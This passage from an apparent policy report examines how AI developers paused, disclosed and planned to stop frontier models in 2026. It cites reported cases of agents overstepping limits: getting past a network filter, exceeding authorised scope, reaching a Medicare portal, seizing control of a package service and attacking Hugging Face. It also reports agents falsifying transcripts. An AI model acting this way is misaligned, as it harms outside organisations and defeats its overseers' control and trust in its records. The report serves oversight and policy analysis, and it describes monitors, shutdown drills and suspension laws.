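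| OpenAI, September | An agent got past a network filter on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Anthropic, from late July | Signs that Claude had reached real systems during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors |

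OpenAI's August pause had a fixed length, but the passage of time is a poor condition for restarting. The company resumed its largest planned run on 28 August, only 23 days before the incident that led to the next pause.

The September pause covered much more. Its restart condition was also of a better kind, because it depended on safeguards rather than a date, but OpenAI alone would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Press accounts differed on what triggered the pause. The Press Trust of India described the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Staff need to know which of these incidents required a stop so that they can recognise the next one that does.

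It is unclear when the September pause ended or what evidence satisfied OpenAI. The company released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and later that month agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run. On 1 December, AISI published results from a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These events suggest that OpenAI had resumed at least some of the paused work.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but a model that exceeds its authorised scope can also do damage inside the company. AISI's network tests of GPT-6.2 don't show whether it stays within its instructions better than GPT-6.1 did.

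Anthropic's halt closely matched its cause because it covered the kind of testing that had exposed real targets. In November the company released Mythos 5.2 and postponed training its next generation of models until January. Of these decisions, only that precautionary delay came before a known failure of the relevant protection.

### Telling the victim: the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access.

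The access went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, and the company then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. Most of the delay was therefore in detection, which a reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten. But even a ten-day wait after discovery is long for a victim that may need to cancel passwords and check whether anyone has copied its records.

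Evidence can also disappear in the meantime. If the portal's operators kept access logs for 60 days (an invented figure), they would have lost the 18 June entries by 17 August, more than three weeks before the warning.

A developer that is reluctant to alarm a government before it is certain of the facts could send a short first notice with the time of access, the systems affected and what it does not yet know, then follow up later. OpenAI moved in this direction on 16 September, six days after it told Australia. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a new disclosure framework under which the company said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

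Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed incidents like the Medicare case weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI was faster with the Hugging Face incident, announcing it on 21 July, a day after identifying its agents as the likely attackers, but Hugging Face had already found and disclosed the breach itself.

### Safety cases for continuing training

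In September OpenAI proposed safety cases for continuing frontier training. The method comes from safety-critical industries, where people use it to argue that a system is safe to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to decisions about development, which includes training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards.

A safety case for resuming a training run might claim that an agent can't reach a real target even if one barrier fails, that staff would notice an attempt, and that they could then stop every copy in time. Each claim would need its own evidence. To test the first, a team could attack the sandbox with one barrier switched off. To test the second, it could try to disable the monitor. To test the third, staff could stop a full-sized run without warning and measure how long the last process took to end.

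Reviewers should also look for a single flaw that would undermine several claims. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a shared package service in July. If the same kind of login could both open an internet connection and turn off an alarm, evidence that each protection worked separately would be much less reassuring.

A safety case for training, unlike one for releasing a finished model, has to cover a model that does not exist yet, because training may give the model new abilities or make existing behaviour more common. The developer therefore needs to state the maximum capability the case covers, test the model at intervals and stop training if it exceeds that limit. Otherwise the run could produce a much more capable model than the one the developer had argued was safe to train.

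A safety case would improve on OpenAI's September restart condition because outsiders could dispute its specific claims, while they can do little with a statement of the company's confidence. Someone still has to decide whether the case is good enough, and a developer that writes and approves its own case has an interest in restarting. METR's examination of OpenAI's largest run could supply some independent evidence.

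### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

METR compared 12 company policies in December 2025 and found that nine included conditions under which the company would halt a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had neither.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers could move ahead, which might make the world less safe.

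Critics worried that without a fixed, mandatory stopping point, risk could increase gradually and no single step would seem to justify a pause. The new condition also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the risk is misuse, because an attacker may use a rival's model if it offers the same dangerous capability to the public. The reasoning is much weaker when confinement fails, because the danger comes from the developer's own agents. Fixing a sandbox before restarting protects real organisations from those agents, whatever competitors are doing.

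Anthropic stopped some work in the summer without the old pledge in force, which suggests that it will still accept short, specific halts. Those halts don't show that it would end development of a leading model while competitors continued, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

### Duties to report and powers to stop

| | Status in early December 2026 | What starts the process | Main time limit | Power to stop a model |
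|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None in the reporting duty |
| EU code of practice | In operation for signatories | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days for the first report | The underlying AI Act lets the European Commission seek a model's withdrawal from the EU market |
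| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | An imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours for a verifier to refer the matter | Commerce Secretary could suspend development, internal use or release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | A covered incident | 15 days | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| California's lawsuit | Filed 16 November | Alleged breaches of state law | None | A judge could order changes |
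| US–China channel | Announced 25 September | An AI incident | None announced | None |

Under SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Unless someone was hurt, the Medicare access probably fell outside the law. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, so even a report filed on time would not necessarily reach the victim.

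The EU code is stricter about cyber incidents. Its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model, and two days if the model is involved in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company learns of the model's involvement. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed it even if the company had made the discovery on August 31.

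Internal models are a weak point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. It covers released models, but includes internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The most damaging incident of the summer involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Suspension would require an imminent risk, which could involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

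*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets out the process:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order that identifies the model, the restrictions, the reasons and the criteria for lifting them. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
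3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless a final order replaces it sooner.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.

A model could therefore stay suspended for up to 135 days without a renewal. A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. This would give the government time to act, but a company could lose more than a month's work to a mistaken order. The requirement to state reasons and criteria for lifting the order would be a clear improvement on the suspension of Fable 5, when the government published no technical threshold. A developer could also apply at any time to have the order lifted and get an answer within 14 days.

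An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, connected companies and people who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind someone who had independently downloaded the weights, and a foreign user would be very hard to reach in any case.

The Act's main limitation is that it requires an imminent catastrophe. Agents using an unauthorised message board would hardly have met that requirement in June, although stopping them then could have prevented the later break-in. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to make companies close known gaps earlier. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports another criticism, that the bill would block state laws before the federal system was ready.

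The bill had not become law by December. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, the Democratic co-author, was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting. A new Congress begins in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless it passes before then.

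The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it, even though the attack is a reason to have such a bill.

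California has sued OpenAI under existing law to try to force changes. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards.

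The state wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct. That could change how the company runs its tests, but a court case is far too slow to serve as an emergency stop. The state filed this one 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended.

In September the United States announced a US–China channel for exchanging warnings, along with a wider dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could help if an agent in one country attacked systems in the other, because officials might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the other country's government. Its value depends on developers telling their own governments in time, since a warning delayed by 84 days would prevent little of the harm.

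### A plan for a model above both thresholds

If a closed model could attack well-protected networks without human help and also give a novice serious help with a known biological weapon, its developer would need separate triggers for the two dangers. This is because an agent may cause a cyber incident by itself within minutes, while a biological incident may begin with a customer's conversation and continue in a laboratory for months.

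The developer should also rehearse the plan. An outside team could stage a harmless escape at a random time and measure how quickly staff responded. It would take 59 successful drills in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, so the developer should test the automatic parts of the plan far more often than it can test its staff.

The deadlines below are illustrative, and the last column covers publicly known cases.

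| Decision | What the plan requires | Rehearsed or used? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber trigger | Stop if an agent contacts an unapproved address or uses an unauthorised channel, or if monitoring goes quiet | Partly used: OpenAI stopped a run in September after an agent got past a filter |
| Biological trigger | Stop biology answers if a jailbreak reliably gets serious help with a dangerous agent | No known model-wide stop for this reason |
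| Authority | Any on-call engineer can pause work at once; only a senior safety officer can end the pause | Partly used: AISI staff stopped every run within an hour of an alarm |
| Training, testing and internal use | Stop the affected run, then everything that uses the same model or shares the failed barrier | Used by OpenAI in September |
| Public service | Switch off the dangerous capability, or the whole model if that is impossible | Used: Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a government order |
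| Evidence | Copy logs and memory to storage that agents can't alter; keep the model version | Partly used: investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack, but agents had falsified some transcripts |
| Credentials | Cancel the developer's own keys within an hour; ask other owners to cancel theirs | No known rehearsal |
| Victims | Send a first notice within 24 hours of discovery, even if facts are missing | Used, but far more slowly in the Medicare case |
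| Authorities | Report within 24 hours, then meet each law's deadlines | Legal duties exist; no known rehearsal |
| Biological warning | Tell public health officials and DNA suppliers what to look for, without publishing dangerous details | No known use for an AI incident |
| Stolen weights | Assume that nobody can recover them; help likely targets fix flaws and strengthen screening | No known use for a frontier model |
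| Restart | Find and fix the cause, have outsiders attack the repaired system, publish a summary of the safety case, then resume with a few agents | Partly used: OpenAI and Anthropic added controls, but no known restart met all these conditions |
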